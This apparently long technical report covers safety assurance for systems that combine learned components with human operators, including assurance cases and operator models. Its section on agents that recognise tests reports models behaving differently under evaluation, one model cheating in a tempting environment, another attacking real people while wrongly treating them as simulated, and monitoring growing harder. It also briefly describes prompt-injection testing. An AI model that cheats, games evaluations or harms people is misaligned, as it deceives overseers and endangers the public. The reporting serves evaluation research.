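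Both the taxiing study and the braking study assume that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as inputs in the tests. A departure from this, called a distribution shift, can change the failure rate even if the learned component performs as before. In the overload example, suppose the tests used rested volunteers in ten-minute sessions, who were overloaded in 20% of episodes, while operators on long shifts are overloaded in 40%. The predictor's miss rate is still 10%, but the failure rate rises from 1.9% to 3.8%.

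If the designers know how conditions will differ, they can use the new error rates in the calculation. They can also have the system respond to conditions as it runs. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a parking system that recalculates its confidence in its object detector from measurements of light, rain and fog.

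Conditions that nobody included are harder to deal with. If a designer has tables only for bright and dark conditions, none of them covers snow on the taxiway. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* proposes checking the model against data from the new setting. This can reveal a shift, but only after someone has gathered those data.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

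A measured error rate is an average over inputs that nobody selected to cause trouble. An attacker can select inputs that do, and the overload predictor's test results would not change. If the attacker can make the predictor miss every overload, perhaps by dazzling the eye tracker, the failure rate in the example rises from 1.9% to 10%. If the attacker can also overload the operator in every episode by filling the map with decoys, it rises to 50%.

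Tests of language-model agents now commonly include attacks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. Across 15 attacks, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia. Differences this large are useful for choosing a model, but the rates apply only to those 15 attacks, and a real attacker can invent new ones.

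A proof is much stronger than a measured error rate when an attacker chooses the inputs, because a property that holds for every input in a set also holds for whichever one the attacker picks. The rerouting rule in RESCHU, for example, would still hold if an attacker controlled the hazards.

### Agents that recognise a test

A language-model agent's error rate in tests may be higher or lower than its error rate in use, because the agent may detect signs that a task is artificial and act differently. A network that reads taxiway images does not have this problem, because it produces the same output for the same image in tests and in use.

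Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In these situations, an agent partway through a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real ones.

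Recognising the test does not seem enough to explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told models that they were being evaluated, without saying what for, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the true purpose of the test or a false one changed the results greatly, in opposite directions. Infobae reports that models that guessed the purpose themselves succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. This makes sense, because an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted attack has a reason to ignore it. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

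Other models behave better when they think someone is testing them. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. But if the effect is real, someone who tested only with the extra line would have underestimated the cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

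An evaluator could correct for such an effect if its size and direction were known. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they often aren't. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during behavioural audits, and in 43% of transcripts it linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe.

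A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. Discarding those runs would make the measured failure rate too low.

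#### Making tests harder to recognise

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes having a new model continue the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. This also makes the mix of situations more like what the model will meet after release. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an agent may still notice inconsistencies when another model simulates its tools' responses, and that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

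Tests that models recognise can still help a developer choose between two models. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. However, a failure calculation like the one for overload needs the actual error rate. A gap of 10 to 37 percentage points is at least twice the difference between miss rates of 10% and 15%, and that difference already raised the calculated failure rate by almost a quarter.

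Running more tests does not remove this error. Ten times as many trials would narrow the confidence interval, but it would still be an interval for the rate in tests, not the rate in real use. To estimate the difference between the two, developers have to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and this requires a model that people are already using.

Evaluators often learn from a model's reasoning that it suspects a test, but this may become less reliable. Monitors review an AI system's actions and reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) concludes from the institute's pre-release tests of leading models that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. If models reveal less in their reasoning, the fact that no model mentions being tested will be weaker evidence that none of them noticed.

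## How far can a guarantee cover the human operator?

To prove that no aircraft in RESCHU enters a hazard, analysts would have to assume that the operator always steers within 8.6 seconds of a warning. The proof therefore needs a model of the operator as well as models of the software and the aircraft. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider the human model much harder to build than the others. Engineers design the machine and usually know a good deal about its surroundings, but a person's behaviour depends on psychological, physiological and social factors that are difficult to formalise. Workload, trust and boredom affect performance, but nobody can define them precisely or measure them directly.

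### Two uses of a cognitive model

While the operator works, the overload model in RESCHU predicts what they are about to miss. When a prediction is wrong, the operator gets a late or unnecessary warning. Analysts can also use a cognitive model in place of the operator in a proof, showing that the system is safe when this simulated operator controls it.

An error in a simulated operator is hard to notice because a proof that relies on it can still be logically valid. Suppose the simulated operator always looks back at the map within five seconds, and analysts prove that no aircraft will enter a hazard under that assumption. The proof doesn't cover a real operator who spends 20 seconds looking at a photograph.

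If the overload model both simulated the operator and predicted which hazards the operator would miss, such errors would stay hidden. The simulated operator would miss exactly the hazards the model predicted, and the warnings would look far better than they are.

### Ways of putting a person into a proof

A safety proof about a simplified operator carries over to real people if the simplified one can do everything that real people do. It doesn't matter if the simplified operator can do more. Every behaviour that the model leaves out is an assumption, and analysts have four main ways to choose what to leave out:

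| The operator in the model | What the analysis can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Can do anything at any time | Properties that hold whoever is in charge | Whether a reasonably careful operator would be safe |
| Follows a procedure, with errors inserted | Dangerous combinations of normal steps and slips | Which slips are likely, or why people make them |
| Follows the rules of a simulated mind | Errors that come from memory, attention or habit | Errors whose cause is missing from the theory |
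| Behaves as recorded operators did | How often each error occurs | Behaviour in conditions nobody recorded |

The rerouting proof places no limits on which buttons the operator presses or when. Without such limits, the claim about hazards fails, because a model checker immediately finds a run in which the operator does nothing.

Analysts can also examine the interface without modelling the operator. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, describe this kind of analysis for a pump that delivers medicine into a vein. Three messages on the top line of its screen indicated that medicine was flowing. A model checker found that pressing a function key could replace them with a different message while the pump was still delivering medicine. This could mislead a user, but the analysis can't show whether it would.

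A procedure also describes what the person is trying to do. In another of Bolton and colleagues' examples, a driver sets the cruise control, speeds up to get ahead of a merging car, and then takes their foot off the accelerator for a red light. The car slows only to its cruising speed and runs the light, even though each of the driver's steps was part of the normal procedure.

Analysts can then let the simulated person skip, repeat or swap steps. They have to limit the number of errors because the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 steps and three possible errors at each, there are 60 ways to make one error, 1,710 to make two and 30,780 to make three.

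A simulated mind can produce errors that nobody inserted. One such model represents a cash machine customer who mainly wants cash and may walk away once they have it. A theorem prover showed that the customer could take the cash and leave the card in the machine. Such models are harder to build than procedures, and Bolton and colleagues knew of no study comparing the two approaches.

Some accidents happen because the operator has the wrong idea of what the machine is doing. Analysts can model the operator's beliefs as a state machine and search for moments when it differs from a model of the machine itself. Researchers have used this method to reproduce conditions in which an aircraft passes its cleared altitude because the pilot has misunderstood the autopilot's modes.

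### Learning a driver from a simulation

Full simulations of a mind are too complicated for current tools that construct safe controllers. So in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) extract a small state machine from a large simulation, then look for software that is safe when combined with it. Their case study is a car whose driver and software share control.

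The simulated driver runs in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general program for simulating thought) that selects one if-then rule about every 50 milliseconds. The driver follows another car along a single lane and tries to keep a preferred headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. A gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second, for example, is a headway of 1.5 seconds. At each step, the driver changes the acceleration by:

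Δ*a* = *k*₁Δ*h* + *k*₂(*h* − *h*₀)Δ*t*

Here *h* is the headway, *h*₀ the preferred headway and Δ*t* the length of the step. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the driver reacts to a change in headway and to a difference from *h*₀.

#### How the L* algorithm works

An algorithm called L* then feeds sequences of inputs to the simulation and records the responses. It treats two input sequences as leading to the same state if every continuation it has tried produces the same responses after both.

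Take a simulated operator who receives true and false cues, and who ignores any cue that comes straight after a false one. L* first tries one cue of each kind. The operator acts on both, so L* proposes a model with a single state, in which the operator always acts. It then tests this model on random sequences. After a false cue followed by a true one, the model acts but the operator doesn't, so L* adds a second state and makes further queries to fill in the table:

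| Present state | Cue | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | true | Acts | Trusting |
| Trusting | false | Acts | Wary |
| Wary | true | Ignores | Trusting |
| Wary | false | Ignores | Wary |

The random tests are the weak point. If the operator gave up only after ten false cues in a row, a random sequence of eleven cues would reveal this about once in 1,000 tries. L* might stop before then and produce a model of an operator who never gives up.

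For the driver, the inputs were four levels of headway, and the outputs were the chosen acceleration and the rules that led to it. L* produced an automaton with 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each input in each state.

#### Finding a safe controller

The next step treats driving as a game between the safety software and everything it doesn't control, including the learned driver, the car in front and sensor errors. The software can send a hint, which makes the driver check the headway again, or override the driver and brake.

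A solver determines whether the software can win no matter what the other side does. A standard method marks every state in which the software has lost, then repeatedly marks every state from which the other side can force the game into a marked one, until no more states can be marked. If the starting state is still unmarked, the software has a winning strategy.

The solver, UPPAAL, found a strategy. The software leaves the driver alone when there is no hazard, sends a hint when the headway or the time to collision falls below a warning level, and brakes when either falls below a lower limit. The strategy guarantees that the following car never overtakes the one in front before it reaches its destination. This is a weak safety guarantee, because a gap of a few centimetres would satisfy it.

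If the solver finds no strategy, designers can refine the driver model or give the software more powerful actions. If it finds one, the next step in the framework is to co-simulate the strategy with the full ACT-R driver. Any run that violates the requirement goes back to L*, so that the next automaton includes the behaviour the last one missed. Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied this refinement loop in their case study.

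#### What the guarantee assumes

An ACT-R model can behave in ways that no finite automaton can reproduce, so Hajnorouzi and colleagues say exact learning is infeasible. They also can't guarantee that the refinement loop will converge, although designers can decide in advance when to stop it. L* doesn't learn timing, so the team added timing by hand.

The guarantee holds only if the driver behaves like the learned automaton. Real drivers will do so only if the automaton matches ACT-R and ACT-R matches people. Co-simulation tests only the first match, and the team says trials with people will have to test the second. The automaton also gives exactly one response to each history, whereas real drivers vary. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest learning methods that allow several responses.

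A useful check would be to solve the same game with a driver who can choose any acceleration. The software can override the driver and brake, so it might still win. If it did, the cognitive model would be unnecessary for safety but could still help the software interrupt the driver less often.

### When assistance changes the operator

A model of a human operator can be accurate for one version of a system and wrong for the next. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues found this in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (2011), using RESCU, a search and rescue simulator in which one person directs several robots. Players had eight minutes to collect objects from a building and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end.

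In a first study with 16 participants, scores were highest with four to six robots. With eight, many people sent in more robots than they could get out in time. The team used the recorded behaviour to model the operator and the robots, then searched for the best order for attending to the robots. The model predicted that following this order would add nearly three points to the average score with eight robots.

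Twelve new participants then tried three versions. In Manual, they chose which robot to deal with. In Guided, the software highlighted its recommendation but left the choice to them. In Auto, it selected the robot.

The model's first prediction failed because a computer upgrade had made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the average time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. After the team corrected for this, the model still predicted too many collected objects in Auto. It had assumed that changing who chose the robot would not change how long the operator needed. In fact, people took 1.6 seconds longer with each robot than in the first study, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they hadn't chosen. Once the team put the longer times into the model, its predictions fell within the margin of error.

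Crandall and colleagues conclude that a model's predictions should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. The scores don't establish this, since they didn't differ significantly across the three versions (*p* = 0.61) and the study was small. Eight of the 12 participants liked Guided best and eight liked Auto least, although participants reported less workload with Auto. The stronger argument is that such models will sometimes be wrong, and an operator with a free choice can ignore a bad recommendation if they can tell that it is bad.

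### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Human operators often can't catch an AI system's mistakes. The tendency to rely too much on automated advice is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI system was fictitious, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

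Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct feedback raised accuracy in reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the result.

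Low trust doesn't always stop people from accepting wrong AI recommendations. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group made up mostly of nurses trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

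#### Military cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer.

The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of the easier trials with AI advice, and the cadets in 3.9%. These shares include trials where the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the cause.

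They also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with a first answer that was already correct, so there was nothing to change. The design would produce about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice for the public, which is close to the 1,592 in the analysis.

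#### Airline pilots

Clearer evidence that people don't follow good advice comes from real flights. When two aircraft get too close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, used European radar data from more than nine million flight hours to check what happened next:

| Response | 8 seconds after the instruction | 12 seconds after |
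|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| In the opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The eight-second test is too strict for some manoeuvres. International standards assume that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. Over the remaining three seconds, that acceleration changes the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. An aircraft in level flight would pass, because passing requires a descent faster than 1,200 feet per minute. But an aircraft that was climbing at 1,000 feet per minute would be descending at only about 450, so its pilot would fail the test after responding exactly as the standards assume.

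Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, added a second scoring method that allows for reaction time and acceleration, and removed duplicate cases, leaving 1,176 collision-avoidance instructions. Compliance depended on the type of instruction and the scoring method, and in the worst cases only about a third of responses were correct. Pilots often responded incorrectly to instructions to climb or descend, however long the instructions lasted. The radar data don't show why, and some pilots may have had a good reason, but correct responses did increase the vertical distance between the aircraft.

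### What this does to a contract for the operator

TCAS already depends on a contract for the pilot. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* describes an immediate and correct pilot response as essential for the system to work as designed. A proof that assumes "the pilot responds to every warning" could be valid, but the radar data show that it would not apply to many actual encounters.

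Instead of assuming that operators always comply, designers can use a measured compliance rate, as long as it measures the behaviour the proof depends on. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied, on average, for 96.6% of an instruction's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. If safety depends on completing the whole manoeuvre, the relevant figure is 68%.

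The operator's response rate can also depend on the learned component. In the RESCHU experiments, participants were much less likely to look at a cue when the cues were misplaced. A contract for the operator therefore needs an assumption about how accurate the cues are, and designers can't reuse a response rate measured with a good predictor for a poor one. Larwood and colleagues point out that the same fault can have opposite effects on people. If an air traffic controller often can't understand the AI's recommendations, the controller may start to ignore them or may accept them anyway.

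A contract that requires the operator to follow every recommendation is also a bad one if recommendations can be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An operator who follows them all meets the contract and makes 50 errors. Another operator rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, and so follows 10 wrong recommendations and rejects 95 right ones. This operator breaks the contract but is safer if following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

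### Enforcing and testing assumptions

Designers can build the interface so that some assumptions about the operator are always true, instead of taking them all on trust. For example, the cash machine's designers changed the order of the steps so that the customer has to take the card before the cash comes out. The theorem prover then showed that the simulated customer could no longer leave the card behind. Bolton and colleagues also describe a hospital device for identifying patients and equipment. Its designers added a "protection envelope", software that prevents normal use of the device from producing incorrect or corrupted data.

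Aircraft makers have tried something similar with collision warnings. Airbus offers one cockpit function that helps crews follow TCAS instructions and another that reduces the number of instructions in crowded airspace. But automation can introduce its own problems. When Pritchett and Fleming tested an automatic response, full compliance increased overall, but compliance became much worse for a manoeuvre in which one aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude.

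An interface can require someone to press a button before a proposed detour goes ahead, but it can't ensure that they read the proposal first. Given the finding about effort, it should at least avoid discouraging them from reading by making a proposal no more work to reject than to accept.

Simulators can test assumptions about operators that an interface can't enforce. Some researchers let people operate a formal model as if it were the finished program, then compare their actions with the procedure the proof assumes. Any action that the procedure rules out is a counterexample to the assumption. A test that finds no counterexamples is limited evidence, because its sample size is the number of people, not the number of button presses. If none of 40 operators does anything that the model excludes, as many as 7% of all operators might still do so, at 95% confidence.

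Testing can continue once the system is in use. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring how operators accept recommendations for unusual patterns. In RESCHU, an operator who confirms ten detours in a row, each within half a second, is almost certainly not reading them, and the software could alert a supervisor. Slower confirmations are harder to interpret, because the log would be the same whether an operator spent four seconds studying the new path or finishing a photograph.

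## How is the evidence combined, and what happens when the learned part changes?

A design team may have a proof about the conventional software, test results for the learned component, trials with operators, and monitors that run while the system is in use. None of these alone supports a claim about the whole system. An assurance case is a structured argument that links one top claim to all of them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts: a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually call an assurance case a safety case if its top claim is about safety.

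### An assurance case for the hazard warnings

Take the version of RESCHU in which conventional software always flashes a hazard 15 seconds before contact, and the overload model can only make it flash earlier. Suppose the designers want to claim that trained operators avoid damage in at least 95% of threats. Their case might have six nodes:

| Node | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top | In service, trained operators avoid damage in at least 95% of threats | The five claims below |
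| Flash | Every threatening hazard flashes at least 15 seconds before contact, or at once if it first appears closer than that | Proof about a formal model |
| Code | The program matches the formal model, and the predictor can't alter its memory or delay it | Code analysis, review and tests |
| Predictor | The predictor catches at least 90% of overloads and raises false alarms in at most 8% of other episodes | Tests on recorded episodes |
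| Operator | With warnings of this quality, operators avoid damage in at least 95% of threats | Trials with people |
| Conditions | The number of aircraft, their speed and the eye tracker stay within the range that the trials covered | Runtime monitoring |

The Operator claim is the main part of the argument. The other four claims are meant to show that operators in service get the same warnings, in the same circumstances, as operators in the trials. If the eye tracker fails, the Conditions monitor can switch the system to the plain rule, but the designers then need trials with the plain rule as well.

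The Operator node is also the weakest. The RESCHU experiments used students in ten-minute sessions and did not establish which of two triggers led to less damage. The Flash node is the strongest because its proof covers every order of events the model allows, but a flash protects an aircraft only if someone steers it.

### Assurance 2.0

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, so they tend to look for support and stop when they find it. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter way of writing such cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance.

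Each step in an Assurance 2.0 argument should be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if its subclaims are. A "sideclaim" states the conditions under which this holds. For the top step in the RESCHU case, the sideclaim would be that the five nodes cover every way service could differ from the trials. A reviewer might object that operators on long shifts get tired and that none of the five nodes covers fatigue.

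Assurance 2.0 calls such an objection a defeater and makes it part of the argument. The team has to refute it with evidence, perhaps from longer trials, or accept it as a residual risk and explain why. Either way it stays on record, so later reviewers can see that it has been considered. The argument is finished when assessors can't think of any credible new information that would change their judgement. This standard is very hard to meet for the Operator node, where one more trial could easily change the figure. The team can make it easier to meet by putting the uncertainty into the claim, for example "we have 95% confidence that the rate is above 90%".

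Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The team first states the measured claim, which is what the test found, such as "the predictor caught 180 of 200 recorded overloads". From that it infers the useful claim, which is what it wants to conclude, such as "the predictor catches about 90% of overloads in service". The second step requires an argument that the recordings are representative of conditions in service, and many test reports omit that argument.

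The team also has to ask how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure is the logarithm of this ratio, where *E* is the evidence and *C* the claim:

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

Suppose a component fails either once in 1,000 trials or once in 50. The chance that it completes 20 trials without a failure is 98% at the lower failure rate and 67% at the higher one. The ratio is about 1.5, so the result hardly helps distinguish the two rates. With 300 trials, the chances are 74% and 0.2%, and the ratio is over 300.

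Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident in a modern aircraft caused by software failing to meet its safety requirements. They trace failures to the requirements themselves, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If that pattern holds for systems with learned parts, reviewers should spend more time on the sideclaims than on the proofs.

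### AMLAS

Assurance 2.0 applies to any system, so it doesn't list the claims that a learned component needs. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, lists those claims. Its six stages are to define the component's role in the system, set its safety requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and deploy it. Each stage has a template for the matching part of the argument.

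In the RESCHU case, AMLAS would expand the Predictor node. Developers would turn "warn the operator in time" into targets such as the 90% and 8% above. They would argue that their recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they would keep the verification data away from the people who train the model. They would run into trouble at the data stage, because labelling "overloaded" accurately requires a definition that nobody has.

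AMLAS starts from the hazard analysis of the whole system, so it won't find a hazard that the analysis missed, and new kinds of system bring new hazards. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) list AMLAS among several existing methods, then write new templates for cars that take instructions in ordinary language. They judged the earlier work unsuitable because it did not consider hazards such as a passenger telling the car to reverse when somebody is behind it.

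### Can confidence in the argument be a number?

Suppose assessors are 99% confident in Flash, 95% in Code, 90% in Predictor, 80% in Operator and 90% in Conditions. All five have to be true, so if the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.61

If the doubts never coincide, it drops to 54%. These inputs are invented, and most inputs to such calculations are also invented in the sense that an expert has to supply them. People have long disputed whether the results mean anything.

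In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment, and Graydon and Holloway could often get an implausible answer from the same technique.

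Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply with a new method. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences everywhere, as they once did, because the result sinks towards zero in any large argument. The right calculation depends on how the subclaims relate to each other:

| How two subclaims relate | Calculation | Result for 95% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
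| They remove doubts about the same claim in independent ways | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Each covers its own share of the risk | Average, weighted by risk | 92.5% with equal shares |
| One removes only doubts that the other also removes | Take the higher | 95% |
| Both have to succeed, one after the other | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |

The assessors then multiply by their confidence in the sideclaim. If they are 90% sure that two kinds of test are independent, a confidence of 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. The same two inputs can produce a doubt of 0.5% or 14.5%, depending on how the assessors judge the subclaims to be related.

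#### The counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway imagine a claim with 19 strong subclaims and one very weak one, which a high average would hide. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors must check the logic first, and would reject the argument at that step because one of its premises is not credible. This works when the subclaim is plainly false, but it doesn't help much with one like Operator, which is believable though poorly supported. Bloomfield and Rushby do hope that the numbers will draw attention to such cases.

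In another counterexample, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten pieces at 95% each raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since each piece would deserve less confidence than the whole. Their own formula provides a simpler answer, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten pieces share the stronger subclaim's original weight of one half. The fault therefore affects only an unweighted average.

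Their method also handles an example where an older one fails badly. In the example, a system is safe if its designers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. When confidence in the list's completeness fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, the older method reduced confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%. The new method multiplies by confidence in the list, so confidence in safety also falls to nearly zero, as it should.

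These replies address the counterexamples but not Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, that nobody had tested whether the methods improve decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no such test either. They acknowledge that few practitioners in published surveys and interviews showed much enthusiasm for numbers.

#### Separating doubt from ignorance

A single percentage can't distinguish strong conflicting evidence from very little evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, instead use three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* results in favour and *s* against, they are:

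- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Eight successes and no failures give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Eighty successes and 20 failures give almost the same belief, 0.78, but an uncertainty of only 0.02 and a disbelief of 0.20. More testing could change the first assessment substantially but would barely change the second.

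Herd and colleagues also give each step of the argument its own uncertainty. In their example, belief in the top claim was only 0.86 even when they treated all the evidence as certain. They acknowledge that experts have to supply more numbers as the argument grows, and that the formulas for combining evidence assume independent sources, which is often false when several measurements come from the same dataset or model.

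#### What the numbers are good for

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers and evaluators may find a number for confidence in the top claim useful. Such numbers are easiest to defend when used for comparisons. In the RESCHU case, increasing confidence in Flash from 99% to 100% raises confidence in the top claim from 61% to 62%, while increasing confidence in Operator from 80% to 90% raises it to 69%. Someone who doubts the 61% can still conclude from this comparison that the next month's budget should go on trials with people.

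Numbers can also show how much depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this. Suppose an argument supports a rate of one failure in a billion hours, assessors are 99% confident in it, and the rate would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall rate is:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

That is about 10,000 times the rate in the argument. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so improving the system further would make almost no difference.

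### What a change breaks

An assurance case is about a particular system in a particular setting. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional cases assume engineers can freeze the configuration after certifying it. That assumption often fails for AI applications, because an outside company may update the underlying model without telling the application's developers.

For the RESCHU case, the damage depends on the change:

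| Change | What survives | What the team must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the same predictor on new data | Flash, Code | Predictor; Operator if the warnings change noticeably |
| Learning in operation | Flash, and Code if the analysis included the update mechanism | Predictor after each update; Operator at intervals |
| A new model version with a different design or supplier | Flash | Code, for memory and timing; Predictor; Operator |
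| New operating conditions with the same software | Flash, if its assumptions still hold | Predictor, Operator, and the limits in Conditions |

Flash survives a change of predictor for the same reason that a gate survives one: its proof doesn't refer to the predictions.

#### Retraining

A test set becomes less reliable each time the team reuses it to test a retrained predictor. Suppose the team trains 20 versions that each miss 10% of overloads on average, and tests them all on the same 200 overloads. By luck alone, the best-scoring version will miss only about 6%. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the Predictor claim will be too optimistic. The team can avoid this by choosing a version with one set of recordings and reporting its result on another set that nobody has used before.

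A component's errors can also change when its score does not. If two versions each miss 10% of overloads and their misses are unrelated, the new version will miss some overloads that the old one would have caught, amounting to 9% of all overloads. Operators who had learned where the old warnings were unreliable then have to learn again. The team may therefore need new trials with people even though the Predictor node passes.

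#### Learning in operation

Test results for a component that keeps learning can go out of date. If it updates every night, yesterday's error rates describe an earlier version. Designers can limit what it learns, as with the copilot's warning threshold, so that a proof covers every value it might reach. But such a proof establishes only the properties that hold for all those values, and the error rate can still change from one value to another.

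Another problem is that the predictor influences the data it learns from. Suppose it flashes a hazard, the operator steers away, and the log records no damage. A simple learning procedure would treat the situation as safe and make the predictor less likely to flash a similar hazard next time. The log therefore becomes more misleading as the warnings become more effective. Designers can avoid this by training only on simulator data, or by withholding some early warnings at random and comparing the outcomes, though withholding warnings would be hard to justify with real aircraft.

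#### New operating conditions

Changed conditions are easy to miss because nobody installs new software. A police department might go from five aircraft to seven, or buy faster ones. If the speed doubles, a hazard that appears 50 pixels away leaves the operator less than four seconds after the software's delays, but participants in the experiments took an average of 5.5 seconds to act after looking at a cue. The aircraft would be lost even though the Flash proof was still valid. A monitor can catch a change in speed or in the number of aircraft, but not in something that nobody thought to measure, such as how much the operators slept.

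### Keeping the case up to date

Teams usually maintain assurance cases by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found this work costly and error-prone. The survey also found that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic, which causes needless rework. The paper proposes a framework in which the assurance case changes along with the system.

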